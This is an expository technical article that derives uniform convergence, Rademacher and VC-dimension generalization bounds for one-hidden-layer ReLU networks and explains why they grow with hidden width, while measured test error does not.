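# Uniform convergence bounds for neural networks and why they grow with hidden width

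## What a uniform convergence bound says

In statistical learning theory, a uniform convergence bound is a theorem that limits the gap between a function's error on its training data and its error on new data. The limit holds for every function in a class at once, so it covers whichever function a training procedure picks from that class. Many of the bounds derived for neural networks grow with width, the number of units in the hidden layer, although the measured error on new data usually does not. Finding out where width enters these bounds, and whether it has to, requires the derivation, most of which is not specific to neural networks.

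### Training error, true error and the gap

Take a task with two labels, $+1$ and $-1$. An example is a pair $(x,y)$, where $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers (the pixels of an image, say) and $y$ is its label. Someone draws $n$ examples independently from one distribution $D$, and a function $f$ guesses labels from inputs. The training error of $f$ is the share of the $n$ examples it gets wrong, and its true error is the probability that it gets a fresh example wrong:

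$$\hat E(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf 1[f(x_i)\neq y_i],\qquad E(f)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}[f(x)\neq y].$$

The generalization gap is $E(f)-\hat E(f)$, so a function with 2% training error and 7% true error has a gap of 5 percentage points. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) and some other works use the absolute value, but the harmful case is a training error below the true error. We can't compute the true error because we don't know $D$, so we estimate it with the test error, which is the error on examples kept out of training.

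A function can have a small gap and still have a large error. For example, a function that answers $+1$ to everything has almost no gap but is useless. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) splits the total error into three parts: how well the best function in the class could do, how far training falls short of the best fit to the data, and how far errors on a finite sample differ from true errors. Uniform convergence deals only with the third part.

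### Why the choice of function matters

For a function that someone fixed before seeing the data, the law of large numbers is enough. Its mistakes on the $n$ examples are independent events, each with probability $E(f)$, so their average settles near $E(f)$. Hoeffding's inequality puts a rate on this:

$$\Pr\big[\,|E(f)-\hat E(f)|\ge\varepsilon\,\big]\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right side equal to a tolerated failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$. With 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.014.

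A trained function's training error may be far from its true error, because the same examples are used both to train the function and to measure its training error. For example, suppose a lookup table stores every training example with its label and answers $+1$ to any other input. Its training error is zero, as long as no input appears with both labels, but its true error can be anywhere from 0 to 1.

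Choosing the best of many functions can produce a training error far below the true error, even without memorization. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares learning to choosing an archer for a competition by letting each candidate shoot once. If there are enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bullseye by luck and be chosen. Suppose we test 1,000 functions on 20 training examples, and the functions' labels all came from independent coin flips. Every function has a true error of 0.5. A given function has about a 0.13% chance of getting 17 or more right, but the chance that at least one of the thousand does so is about 72%. That function would have a training error of 15% or less, at least 35 percentage points below its true error.

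Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, locates the mistake in the order of two phrases. Hoeffding's inequality gives, for every $f$ separately, a high probability that the sample is a fair one for $f$. Each function may have its own set of unlucky samples, and the inequality leaves open which samples those are. For all it shows, every sample could be unlucky for exactly the function that training produces from it. A uniform convergence bound moves "for every $f$" inside the probability:

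$$\Pr\big[\text{for every } f\in\mathcal H:\ E(f)-\hat E(f)\le\varepsilon\big]\ge 1-\delta.$$

Here $\mathcal H$ is the hypothesis class, the set of functions over which the bound has to hold. If training always returns a function in $\mathcal H$, the bound applies to that function no matter how training found it.

### Counting the functions

When $\mathcal H$ is finite, one more inequality does the job. The union bound limits the probability that at least one of several bad events happens by the sum of their probabilities. With $|\mathcal H|$ functions, each with a failure probability of at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$, the chance that any of them strays by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $2|\mathcal H|e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$, as Zhao does, gives the finite-class bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f$ in $\mathcal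 H$ satisfies

$$|E(f)-\hat E(f)|\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal H|+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 1,000 functions, $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the numerator is $6.91+3.69=10.60$. Dividing by 20,000 gives 0.00053, and the square root is about 0.023. Going from one function to a thousand raises the limit from 0.014 to 0.023, and going to a million raises it only to 0.030, because the limit depends on the logarithm of the class size. In the coin-flip case, with 20 examples, the same formula gives 0.51, and the winning function's gap of 0.35 is below that limit.

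Other uniform convergence bounds often have the same form. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) summarizes it as the square root of "complexity" over $n$, with different measures of complexity replacing $\ln|\mathcal H|$.

The bound requires the class to be fixed before the data are seen, a condition that is easy to break without noticing. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example in arithmetic modulo 19. An unknown function takes 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The obvious guess is $f(x)=x$, from the class of straight lines, which has 361 members. But the cubic $x^3-4x^2-6x+9$ also fits, and it predicts 9 at zero, where the line predicts 0. There are 130,321 polynomials of degree at most three, so choosing the cubic looks like overfitting. Yet the cubic also belongs to the class $x^3-4x^2+ax+b$, which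 has 361 members too. The finite-class bound would treat the two small classes the same if both had been fixed in advance, but the second class takes its leading terms from a function that was fitted to the data.

The finite-class bound is infinite for neural networks, because their weights are real numbers and the class $\mathcal H$ is therefore infinite, which makes $\ln|\mathcal H|$ infinite too. The union bound is also loose, because it adds up failure probabilities even for functions that agree on nearly every input and therefore fail on nearly the same samples. A better bound uses a measure of how differently the functions in a class can behave on $n$ points. The oldest such measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way. Most bounds based on the size of the weights use another measure, Rademacher complexity.

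### Rademacher complexity

Let $\mathcal G$ be a class of functions $g$ of an example $z=(x,y)$. For now, think of each $g$ as the loss of some $f$, with values between 0 and 1. Flip a fair coin for each training example to get signs $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_n$, each $+1$ or $-1$. The empirical Rademacher complexity of $\mathcal G$ on the sample $S$ is

$$\hat{\mathcal R}_S(\mathcal G)=\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{g\in\mathcal G}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,g(z_i)\Big].$$

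The supremum, $\sup$, is the largest value that any function in the class reaches or comes arbitrarily close to. To compute the complexity, one draws random signs, finds the function that correlates with them best, records the correlation, and averages over all draws. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, also interpret the signs as randomly splitting the sample into a pretend training set and a pretend test set. The complexity then measures the worst difference between the two, averaged over the splits, which makes it less surprising that it controls the gap.

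The proof that it does so goes by the name of symmetrization. Write $\Phi(S)$ for the largest gap in the class,

$$\Phi(S)=\sup_{g\in\mathcal G}\Big(\mathbb E[g]-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g(z_i)\Big).$$

The awkward part is the true mean $\mathbb E[g]$, which depends on the unknown distribution. So bring in a second sample $z'_1,\dots,z'_n$ from the same distribution. It is purely a device of the proof, and as the survey *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains, people call it a ghost sample because nobody ever has to draw it. The average of $g$ over the ghost sample has mean $\mathbb E[g]$, so it can stand in for the true mean. The supremum of an average is never more than the average of the suprema, and therefore

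$$\mathbb E_S[\Phi(S)]\le\mathbb E_{S,S'}\Big[\sup_{g\in\mathcal G}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(g(z'_i)-g(z_i)\big)\Big].$$

Both samples come from the same distribution, so exchanging $z_i$ with $z'_i$ leaves the expectation as it was. The exchange flips the sign of the $i$-th term. One may therefore put any pattern of signs $\sigma_i$ in front of the terms, and also average over all patterns:

$$\mathbb E_S[\Phi(S)]\le\mathbb E_{S,S',\sigma}\Big[\sup_{g\in\mathcal G}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\big(g(z'_i)-g(z_i)\big)\Big].$$

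Now split the sum into its ghost half and its real half. The supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema, and $-\sigma_i$ has the same distribution as $\sigma_i$, so each half contributes one Rademacher complexity. The result is

$$\mathbb E_S[\Phi(S)]\le 2\,\mathbb E_S\big[\hat{\mathcal R}_S(\mathcal G)\big].$$

This is a statement about the average sample. To get one about the sample in hand, note that replacing a single example changes $\Phi(S)$ by at most $1/n$. McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's from averages to any quantity with this property, then keeps $\Phi(S)$ within $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ above its mean, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The complexity on the right is still an average over samples. It too moves by at most $1/n$ when one example changes, so a second use of McDiarmid's inequality, with $\delta/2$ for each use, swaps it for the complexity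 on the actual data. The standard bound follows. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $g$ in $\mathcal G$ satisfies

$$\mathbb E[g]\le\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g(z_i)+2\hat{\mathcal R}_S(\mathcal G)+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The factor 3 comes from one deviation for the gap and two for the doubled complexity. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues state the bound with this constant. Nagarajan pairs the empirical complexity with the smaller term $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$, which belongs with the averaged complexity, so that version of the formula needs correcting before use. At $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the bound's last term, including the factor 3, is 0.041.

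The argument is sound. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) proves a two-sided version in the proof language Lean, where a computer checks every step. It also addresses a question that textbooks tend to skip, which is whether probabilities involving a supremum over uncountably many functions are well defined. They are if the functions vary continuously with their parameters, and networks with a continuous loss meet that condition.

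Two extreme cases show the scale. If the class holds a single function, it is fixed before the signs are drawn, so each $\sigma_i g(z_i)$ averages to zero and the complexity is 0. The bound then shrinks to its last term, as it should for a function fixed in advance. (The main definition in Sonoda and colleagues has an absolute value inside the supremum, and under it a single function that always equals 1 has complexity of about 0.008 at $n=10{,}000$ instead of 0.) At the other extreme, suppose the functions output $+1$ or $-1$ and the class can produce every pattern of signs on the sample. Some function then matches any random signs exactly, so the correlation and the complexity are both 1. Turning outputs into 0–1 losses halves the complexity, and the factor 2 in the bound doubles it again, so the bound on the true error is at least 1. Such a bound is called vacuous because no error rate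 can exceed 1.

For the 1,000 functions from before, a standard lemma of Massart bounds the complexity of the losses by $\tfrac12\sqrt{2\ln(1000)/n}$, which is 0.019. The full bound on the gap is about 0.078, more than three times the 0.023 from plain counting. The Rademacher bound is looser where both apply, but it also works for infinite classes.

In principle, one could compute $\hat{\mathcal R}_S$ from the data alone, but this would mean solving one optimization problem for each of $2^n$ sign patterns, as Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues point out. People therefore bound it analytically, which requires specifying the class.

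### The network and its norms

The simplest network with a width has one hidden layer. It has $h$ hidden units, and $h$ is its width. Unit $j$ multiplies the input by a weight vector $w_j$ and passes the result through the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The output is a weighted sum of the units:

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^h u_j\max(0,\,w_j\cdot x).$$

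The vectors $w_j$ are the rows of the hidden weight matrix $W$, which has $h$ rows and $d$ columns, and the numbers $u_j$ are the entries of the output vector $u$. Constant offsets, or biases, are left out to keep the formulas short. The network has $p=h(d+1)$ parameters, so doubling the width $h$ doubles the count. With a 28-by-28-pixel image and 1,000 hidden units, there are 785,000 parameters. For networks with several hidden layers, Jiao and colleagues define width as the size of the largest hidden layer.

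The output is now a real number, and its sign is the predicted label. The class of all such networks has infinite Rademacher complexity, because scaling up $u$ scales up any correlation with the random signs by the same factor. We therefore need to limit the size of the weights. This report uses two measures of the size of a matrix.

- The spectral norm $\|W\|_2$ is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector, the maximum of $\|Wx\|/\|x\|$ over all nonzero $x$.
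- The Frobenius norm $\|W\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. It is never smaller than the spectral norm.

A matrix's spectral and Frobenius norms can differ a lot. The identity matrix with 1,000 rows leaves every vector unchanged, so its spectral norm is 1, but its Frobenius norm is $\sqrt{1000}\approx 32$. Untrained networks show a similar gap. Nagarajan notes that when a square matrix between two hidden layers of width $h$ has random entries of typical size $1/\sqrt h$, its Frobenius norm grows like $\sqrt h$ while its spectral norm hardly changes. A bound that contains Frobenius norms can therefore grow with width even if $h$ doesn't appear in its formula.

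### From scores to mistakes

We still have to connect the size of real outputs to the number of mistakes. The margin of $f$ on an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any wrong class. With two labels and one output, the margin is $y f(x)$, which is positive when the prediction is right and large when the output is far on the correct side of zero. The 0–1 loss depends only on the sign of the margin and jumps from 1 to 0 at zero. Because of this jump, a tiny change in the output can change the loss completely, so limiting the size of the outputs does not control the loss.

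The ramp loss replaces the zero-one loss's jump at margin zero with a slope. For a threshold $\gamma>0$, it is 1 when the margin is zero or less, falls linearly to 0 as the margin rises from 0 to $\gamma$, and is 0 for larger margins. With $\gamma=2$, a margin of $0.5$ gives a loss of $0.75$ and a margin of 3 gives a loss of 0.

A function $\varphi$ is Lipschitz with constant $\ell$ if $|\varphi(s)-\varphi(t)|\le\ell\,|s-t|$ for all $s$ and $t$. The ReLU has constant 1 and the ramp loss has constant $1/\gamma$. By Talagrand's contraction lemma, applying a function with constant $\ell$ to the outputs of every function in a class multiplies the class's Rademacher complexity by at most $\ell$. So if $\mathcal F$ is a class of real-valued networks, their ramp losses have complexity at most $\hat{\mathcal R}_S(\mathcal F)/\gamma$.

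The ramp loss is never below the 0–1 loss, and it is never above the loss that charges 1 for every margin under $\gamma$. Put these facts into the standard bound, and with probability at least $1-\delta$ every $f$ in $\mathcal F$ satisfies

$$E(f)\le\hat E_\gamma(f)+\frac{2}{\gamma}\hat{\mathcal R}_S(\mathcal F)+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\hat E_\gamma(f)$ is the share of training examples with a margin below $\gamma$. Suppose that share is 5%, $\gamma$ is 1 and the complexity is 0.05. With 10,000 examples the true error is then at most $0.05+0.10+0.041$, or about 19%. If the complexity is 0.5 instead, the middle term alone is 1 and the bound is vacuous.

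The margin matters only relative to the size of the weights. Multiplying $u$ by ten makes every margin ten times larger without changing any prediction, so $\gamma$ can be ten times larger. But the class then has to contain the scaled network, so its complexity also grows tenfold and the ratio of complexity to $\gamma$ does not change.

### The order of work

Someone who wants to derive a bound of this kind and try it on a trained network has five things to do.

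1. Choose a loss, here the ramp loss with some $\gamma$.
2. Choose a class that will contain the trained network, usually by limiting one or more norms of the weights. Nagarajan recommends first measuring which quantities training keeps small in practice.
3. Bound the Rademacher complexity of the class by a formula in $n$, the norm limits and $R$, the largest length of an input vector. Width enters at this step, either as an explicit factor or inside a norm.
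4. Insert the values measured on the trained network.
5. Test the result against the measured gap.

The norms in the fourth step are known only after training, but the class must be fixed before seeing the data. The usual solution is to prove the bound for a series of norm limits, such as 2, 4, 8 and so on, and to give the $k$-th limit a failure probability of $\delta/2^k$, so that the probabilities sum to $\delta$. After training, one uses the smallest limit that fits. Splitting $\delta$ this way adds little to the bound. In the running example, the last term rises from 0.041 to 0.069 at the tenth limit, which is 1,024. The same method works for $\gamma$.

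How to run the test in the fifth step is partly a matter of judgement. With 10,000 held-out examples, one can estimate the true error of a single trained network to within 0.014, so getting a small number doesn't require a uniform convergence bound. Nagarajan objects that this estimate doesn't explain why training on the other examples led to a function that does well on these. Bounds meant as explanations may use only what was available in training, and their constants are often so loose that the values exceed 1. Nagarajan therefore suggests the milder test of whether the bound changes with the real gap when someone varies the amount of data, the label noise or the width.

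## Bounding the gap by counting parameters

The finite-class bound depends on the number of functions in the class, so it is infinite for a neural network. But there are only $2^n$ ways to assign one of two labels to each of $n$ inputs, so even an infinite class produces at most $2^n$ different lists of predictions on them. If the class produces far fewer, the number of lists can replace $|\mathcal H|$ in the bound. For neural networks, this number depends mostly on the number of parameters $p$, so the oldest bounds grow with width because wider networks have more parameters.

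### Counting label patterns

Call the list of labels that a function gives to $n$ inputs its label pattern. The growth function of a class is the largest number of different patterns that the class can produce on any $n$ inputs:

$$\Pi(n)=\max_{x_1,\dots,x_n}\big|\{(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n)):f\in\mathcal H\}\big|.$$

For example, consider the class of functions that output $+1$ for every number at or above some cut-off and $-1$ for every number below it. There are infinitely many cut-offs, but a function's outputs on ten different numbers depend only on how many of them lie below its cut-off. That count can be anything from 0 to 10, so the class produces 11 of the 1,024 possible patterns.

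Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, based the original uniform convergence theorem on this count. They couldn't apply the union bound directly to the patterns, because two functions that agree on all the training inputs may disagree elsewhere and so have different true errors. A ghost sample solves this problem by replacing the true error with the error on $n$ further examples, so that only the labels on $2n$ inputs matter. The theorem, as presented in Georgia Tech's *A second look at the theory of generalization*, therefore contains $\Pi(2n)$.

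The route through Rademacher complexity needs only $\Pi(n)$. By Massart's lemma, a class with $N$ patterns on the sample has losses with complexity at most $\sqrt{\ln N/(2n)}$. Put this into the standard bound, and with probability at least $1-\delta$ every $f$ in $\mathcal H$ satisfies

$$E(f)\le\hat E(f)+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln\Pi(n)}{n}}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

If the class can produce all $2^n$ patterns, the middle term is $\sqrt{2\ln 2}\approx1.18$ for every $n$, so the bound is vacuous and more data doesn't help. For the bound to be useful, $\ln\Pi(n)$ must grow more slowly than $n$.

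### Shattering and the VC dimension

A class shatters a set of points if it can label them in every possible way. Its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. In *Growth Functions and VC Dimension*, Sutherland (2025) gives the example of circles in the plane, where each function outputs $+1$ inside its circle and $-1$ outside. Circles can label the three corners of an equilateral triangle in all eight ways. They cannot do this for three points on a line, because any circle containing the two outer points also contains the middle one, but shattering one set of three is enough to make the VC dimension at least 3. Circles cannot shatter any set of four points, so the VC dimension is exactly 3. For linear classifiers in $d$ dimensions, which output $+1$ on one side of a flat boundary and $-1$ on the other, the VC dimension is $d+1$.

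The Sauer–Shelah lemma connects this single number to the growth function. If the VC dimension is $v$, then for $n\ge v$

$$\Pi(n)\le\sum_{i=0}^{v}\binom{n}{i}\le\Big(\frac{en}{v}\Big)^{v}.$$

The sum is the number of ways to choose at most $v$ of the $n$ points. Sutherland derives the lemma from Pajor's result that the number of patterns a class produces on a set $S$ is at most the number of subsets of $S$ it shatters, including the empty set. The proof is by induction on the number of patterns.

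1. If there is only one pattern, the class shatters the empty set, and one is at least one.
2. If there are more, some point $x$ in $S$ gets both labels. Split the class into the functions that label $x$ with $+1$ and those that label it with $-1$. The two halves have no pattern in common, so their pattern counts add up to the count for the whole class. By induction, each half shatters at least as many subsets as it has patterns.
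3. Neither half shatters a subset containing $x$, because all its functions agree on $x$. A subset $T$ that both halves shatter appears twice in the total. But in that case the whole class shatters both $T$ and $T$ with $x$ added, so there are two subsets to account for the two appearances.

No shattered subset has more than $v$ points, so the lemma follows. For the cut-off functions, $v=1$ and $n=10$ give $1+10=11$, which is the number of patterns found above.

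Up to $v$ points, the largest number of patterns doubles with every extra point, and beyond $v$ it grows no faster than a fixed power of $n$. A linear classifier on 784 inputs has $v=785$. On 60,000 examples it produces at most about $10^{1819}$ patterns out of roughly $10^{18062}$ possible ones. Only the logarithm of this count enters the bound, so the middle term is 0.37. In general the lemma makes this term $\sqrt{2v(\ln(n/v)+1)/n}$, which reaches 1 when $v$ is about 19% of $n$.

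Zhao warns that the VC dimension need not be related to the number of parameters. The standard example is the sign of $\sin(\omega x)$, which has one parameter and infinite VC dimension. For instance, $\omega=101\pi$ gives the points 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 the labels $+,-,+$, because $\sin(10.1\pi)$ and $\sin(0.101\pi)$ are positive and $\sin(1.01\pi)$ is negative. Each decimal digit of $\omega/\pi$ before the last sets the label of one point, so a number with more digits can fit the labels of more points. To get a bound in terms of $p$, we therefore need to show that a ReLU network can't encode arbitrarily many labels in each of its weights.

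### The upper bound for ReLU networks

From here on the network also has biases, because its units need them to respond to boundaries that miss the origin:

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{h}u_j\max(0,\,w_j\cdot x+b_j)+c.$$

With $h$ extra numbers $b_j$ and one $c$, the parameter count is $p=h(d+2)+1$.

The proof fixes the $n$ inputs and lets the parameters vary. Every choice of parameters is a point in a $p$-dimensional space, and the question is into how many regions the label patterns divide that space. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, answer it with a lemma that goes back to Warren. If $m$ polynomials have degree at most $k$ in $q$ variables, with $q\le m$, then their signs form at most

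$$2\Big(\frac{2emk}{q}\Big)^{q}$$

different patterns. The number of variables is in the exponent, while the number of polynomials and their degree are only in the base. A sine has no finite degree, so the lemma doesn't cover it.

A ReLU network's output is a piecewise polynomial function of its parameters. For one hidden layer, the argument takes two steps.

1. The input to unit $j$ on example $i$ is $w_j\cdot x_i+b_j$, which has degree 1 in the parameters. There are $nh$ such polynomials in $h(d+1)$ variables, so they have at most $2(2en/(d+1))^{h(d+1)}$ sign patterns. Each pattern corresponds to a region of parameter space in which every unit is on for certain examples and off for the others.
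2. Inside one region the maximum disappears from the formula. The output on example $i$ is the sum of $u_j(w_j\cdot x_i+b_j)$ over the units that are on, plus $c$. This has degree 2 in all $p$ parameters. The $n$ outputs therefore have at most $2(4en/p)^p$ sign patterns in each region, provided that $n\ge p$.

Multiplying the two counts gives

$$\Pi(n)\le4\Big(\frac{2en}{d+1}\Big)^{h(d+1)}\Big(\frac{4en}{p}\Big)^{p}.$$

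The logarithm of the right side is roughly $p$ times some logarithmic factors. Shattering $n$ points requires $2^n$ patterns, and the right side is smaller than $2^n$ once $n$ is a large enough multiple of $p\log p$. So the VC dimension is at most of order $p\log p$. For 600 hidden units and 784 inputs, solving the inequality numerically gives an upper bound of about 11.5 million, or 24 times the number of parameters.

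For deeper networks, Bartlett and colleagues repeat the first step for each layer. The input to a unit in a later layer is a polynomial in the parameters of that layer and all earlier ones, so weights near the input enter the exponent again at every step. This repetition adds a factor of up to $L$, so the VC dimension of a network with $L$ layers, counting the output layer, is at most of order $pL\log p$. For a fixed depth and large $p$, this improves on an older bound of order $p^2$, as *Neural Networks With Dense Computational Graphs Are Not Universal Approximators* (2026) notes.

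Bartlett and colleagues also prove a lower bound. There is a constant $C$ such that, whenever $p>CL>C^2$, some ReLU network with at most $L$ layers and $p$ parameters has VC dimension at least $pL\log(p/L)/C$. Their network stores labels in the binary digits of its weights, much as the sine stores them in $\omega$. The first layer selects one weight, and the later layers extract its digits a few at a time and output the digit that the input specifies. The number of digits a network can extract depends on its depth, which is why $L$ multiplies $p$ in the bound.

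This lower bound applies to the best architecture for a given $p$ and $L$, where $L$ must exceed a constant. It does not establish what happens when a network with one hidden layer gets more units.

### A construction that shows the growth with width

*On the capabilities of multilayer perceptrons* (Baum, 1988) gives a construction that settles the case of one hidden layer. Baum used threshold units, which output 0 or 1, but the same idea works for ReLUs.

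A hyperplane is the set of points where $a\cdot x=b$, for some nonzero vector $a$ and number $b$. It is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. Any $d$ points in $d$ dimensions lie on a hyperplane. Points are in general position if no hyperplane contains more than $d$ of them. Points drawn from a continuous distribution such as a Gaussian are almost surely in general position. A hyperplane through $d$ such points therefore contains none of the others.

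Now write $t=a\cdot x-b$ and combine three ReLU units:

$$\frac{\max(0,t+\tau)-2\max(0,t)+\max(0,t-\tau)}{\tau}.$$

This is 1 on the hyperplane, where $t=0$, and it falls to 0 once $|t|$ reaches $\tau$. If $\tau$ is small enough, this bump is 1 at the $d$ chosen points and 0 at every other point in the set. (*Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers* (2018) uses four ReLU-like units per group. Three are enough here because only the height on the hyperplane itself matters.)

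We can realise any labelling of $n$ points by dividing the points labelled $+1$ into groups of at most $d$, giving each group a bump, adding up the bumps and subtracting one half. The result is $+\tfrac12$ at the points labelled $+1$ and $-\tfrac12$ at the rest. There are at most $\lceil n/d\rceil$ groups, so about $3n/d$ units always suffice. We can halve this number by making bumps only for the rarer label and flipping the sign of the output if that label is $-1$.

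A network with $h$ hidden units shatters any $2d\lfloor h/3\rfloor$ points in general position, so its VC dimension is at least that number. The VC dimension therefore grows at least in proportion to $dh$, which is nearly the number of parameters. This lower bound matches the upper bound up to a logarithmic factor. Because the VC dimension itself grows with width, no proof can bound it independently of $h$.

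Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, point out that the VC dimension requires only one shattered set, which might be very unusual. Baum's construction is stronger, since it works for every set in general position. Real images may not be in general position, though. If a corner pixel is black in every image, all the images lie on one hyperplane.

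### The numbers for 60,000 images

MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has $n=60{,}000$ training images, each with $d=28\times 28=784$ pixels. Suppose the task has two labels, such as low digits against high ones. People often summarize the VC bound as $\sqrt{p/n}$, dropping constants and logarithms.

We can also bound the gap without the VC dimension. A computer that stores each weight in 32 bits can represent at most $2^{32p}$ networks, so the class is finite. The natural logarithm of this number is $32p\ln2\approx22.2p$, and the finite-class bound is about $\sqrt{22.2p/(2n)}$.

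| Hidden units $h$ | Parameters $p$ | VC dimension at least | $\sqrt{p/n}$ | Finite-class bound, 32-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7,861 | 4,704 | 0.36 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 78,601 | 51,744 | 1.14 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 786,001 | 522,144 | 3.6 | 12.1 |

Both formulas grow like the square root of the width. The finite-class bound is 3.3 times $\sqrt{p/n}$ at every width, so rounding the weights changes the constant but not the growth. With 8-bit weights, the bound would be 1.9 at 100 hidden units, which is still vacuous.

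The value of 0.36 at ten units isn't a valid bound because it leaves out the constants. With its constants included, the pattern count derived above makes the middle term of the bound 1.65 at ten units, which is worse than both the 1.18 that comes from assuming every pattern is possible and the finite-class bound of 1.2. The middle term is below 1 only for networks with up to three hidden units, and at three it is 0.96. So $\sqrt{p/n}$ is useful for seeing how the bound grows, but not as a limit on the error rate.

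Even with the constants dropped, $\sqrt{p/n}$ exceeds 1 at 77 units, where the parameters begin to outnumber the images. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) trained on 55,000 of the images and put the point at which such bounds become vacuous at 72 units. Bringing $\sqrt{p/n}$ back to 0.36 at 1,000 units would require about 6 million images.

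### Every distribution and every training method

In exchange for these large values, the bound assumes very little. The examples have to be independent draws from one distribution, but it can be any distribution, and the labels may be noisy. The training method can be anything that returns a network of the given size. Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, used a bound of this kind to say how much data a network needs before anyone trains it. They considered threshold networks with $N$ units, counting the output unit, that get at least a share $1-\varepsilon/2$ of the training examples right. With high probability, the true error is then at most $\varepsilon$ if

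$$n\ge\frac{32p}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{32N}{\varepsilon}.$$

For 100 hidden units, 784 inputs and a 10% error, this comes to about 261 million examples. Baum and Haussler thought the constant 32 was certainly too large. Dropping it and the logarithm leaves $p/\varepsilon$, which here is ten examples per weight, or 786,000 examples. This matched Bernard Widrow's rule of thumb, which they wrote seemed to work fairly well in practice. Networks trained since then have often had far more weights than examples.

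A bound with so few assumptions can't be small for a wide network. Suppose a class shatters $N$ points, and let the distribution pick one of them uniformly at random, with labels fixed in any way. After $n$ draws, a share of about $e^{-n/N}$ of the points has not come up. Because the class can produce every labeling, it contains a function that is right on every point in the sample and wrong on all the others. That function has a training error of 0 and a true error of about $e^{-n/N}$, so a uniform convergence bound that covers all distributions must be at least about that large. With the shattered sets from the table and 60,000 examples, the gap is 0.31 at 100 units and 0.89 at 1,000.

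Even a training method that would never choose such a perverse function can have a large true error. If coin flips decide the labels of the $N$ points, the sample contains no information about the labels of points outside it, so any method gets half of those wrong on average. At 1,000 units that means a true error of about 0.45, even though some network in the class makes no mistakes. Baum and Haussler prove a general version for threshold networks with one hidden layer. Any learning algorithm that uses fewer than a constant times $p/\varepsilon$ examples will sometimes return a network with error above $\varepsilon$ on some distribution that some network of the same size fits perfectly. Any bound that depends only on the size of the network and the amount of data must therefore grow with width.

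The bound is weak because it also has to cover distributions that nobody meets in practice. *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* compares the worst case to data chosen by a malicious adversary, and notes that convergence is often much faster. Dziugaite and Roy trained networks with 600 and 1,200 hidden units to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Their best upper bound on the VC dimension rose from 26 million for the smaller network to 56 million for the larger, while the test error was 1.8% for both. The smaller network could also fit random labels almost perfectly, so it had the capacity that the VC dimension measures, but training on the true labels still produced a function with low test error.

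The VC dimension also ignores the size of the weights. A bump has output weights of order $1/\tau$, and $\tau$ must be smaller than the distance from the hyperplane to the nearest other point. In *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues (2020) calculated the total weight of a four-unit version of the construction that fits arbitrary real labels. They defined the total weight as the sum, over all units, of the absolute output weight times the length of the input weight vector, with the bias included. For random points on a sphere with random labels, this total is at least of order $n^2/\sqrt d$, while the smallest total with which any network can fit such data is of order $\sqrt n$. For 60,000 points in 784 dimensions, these are about 130 million and 245, with constants dropped. A class that allows only moderate weights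 would exclude these bump networks at any width. In the 1990s Bartlett showed that for networks with small weights, the fat-shattering dimension, a version of the VC dimension that requires a margin, matters more than the VC dimension.

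## How measured test error changes with width

Researchers who trained networks with far more weights than training examples on images mostly found that extra width lowered the test error, even after the training error had reached zero. Baum and Haussler's sample sizes had suggested that such networks could not be trusted on new data.

### Widening a single hidden layer

For *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014) trained networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs on 50,000 images from MNIST and on 40,000 from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. They shrank every image to 100 pixels, put no penalty on the weights, and increased the number of hidden units from one network to the next. On MNIST, a network with 32 hidden units, and so only 3,520 weights, was enough to bring the training error to zero. Wider networks couldn't fit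 the training images any better, but their test error kept falling. It did not rise even when the weights outnumbered the training images, which on MNIST happens at 455 units.

Once the training error is zero, the generalization gap equals the true error, so a falling test error means a falling gap. In smaller networks, widening lowers both training and test error, and if the training error falls faster, the gap grows, as the bounds would suggest. The conflict with parameter counting is therefore clearest in networks that already fit their training data.

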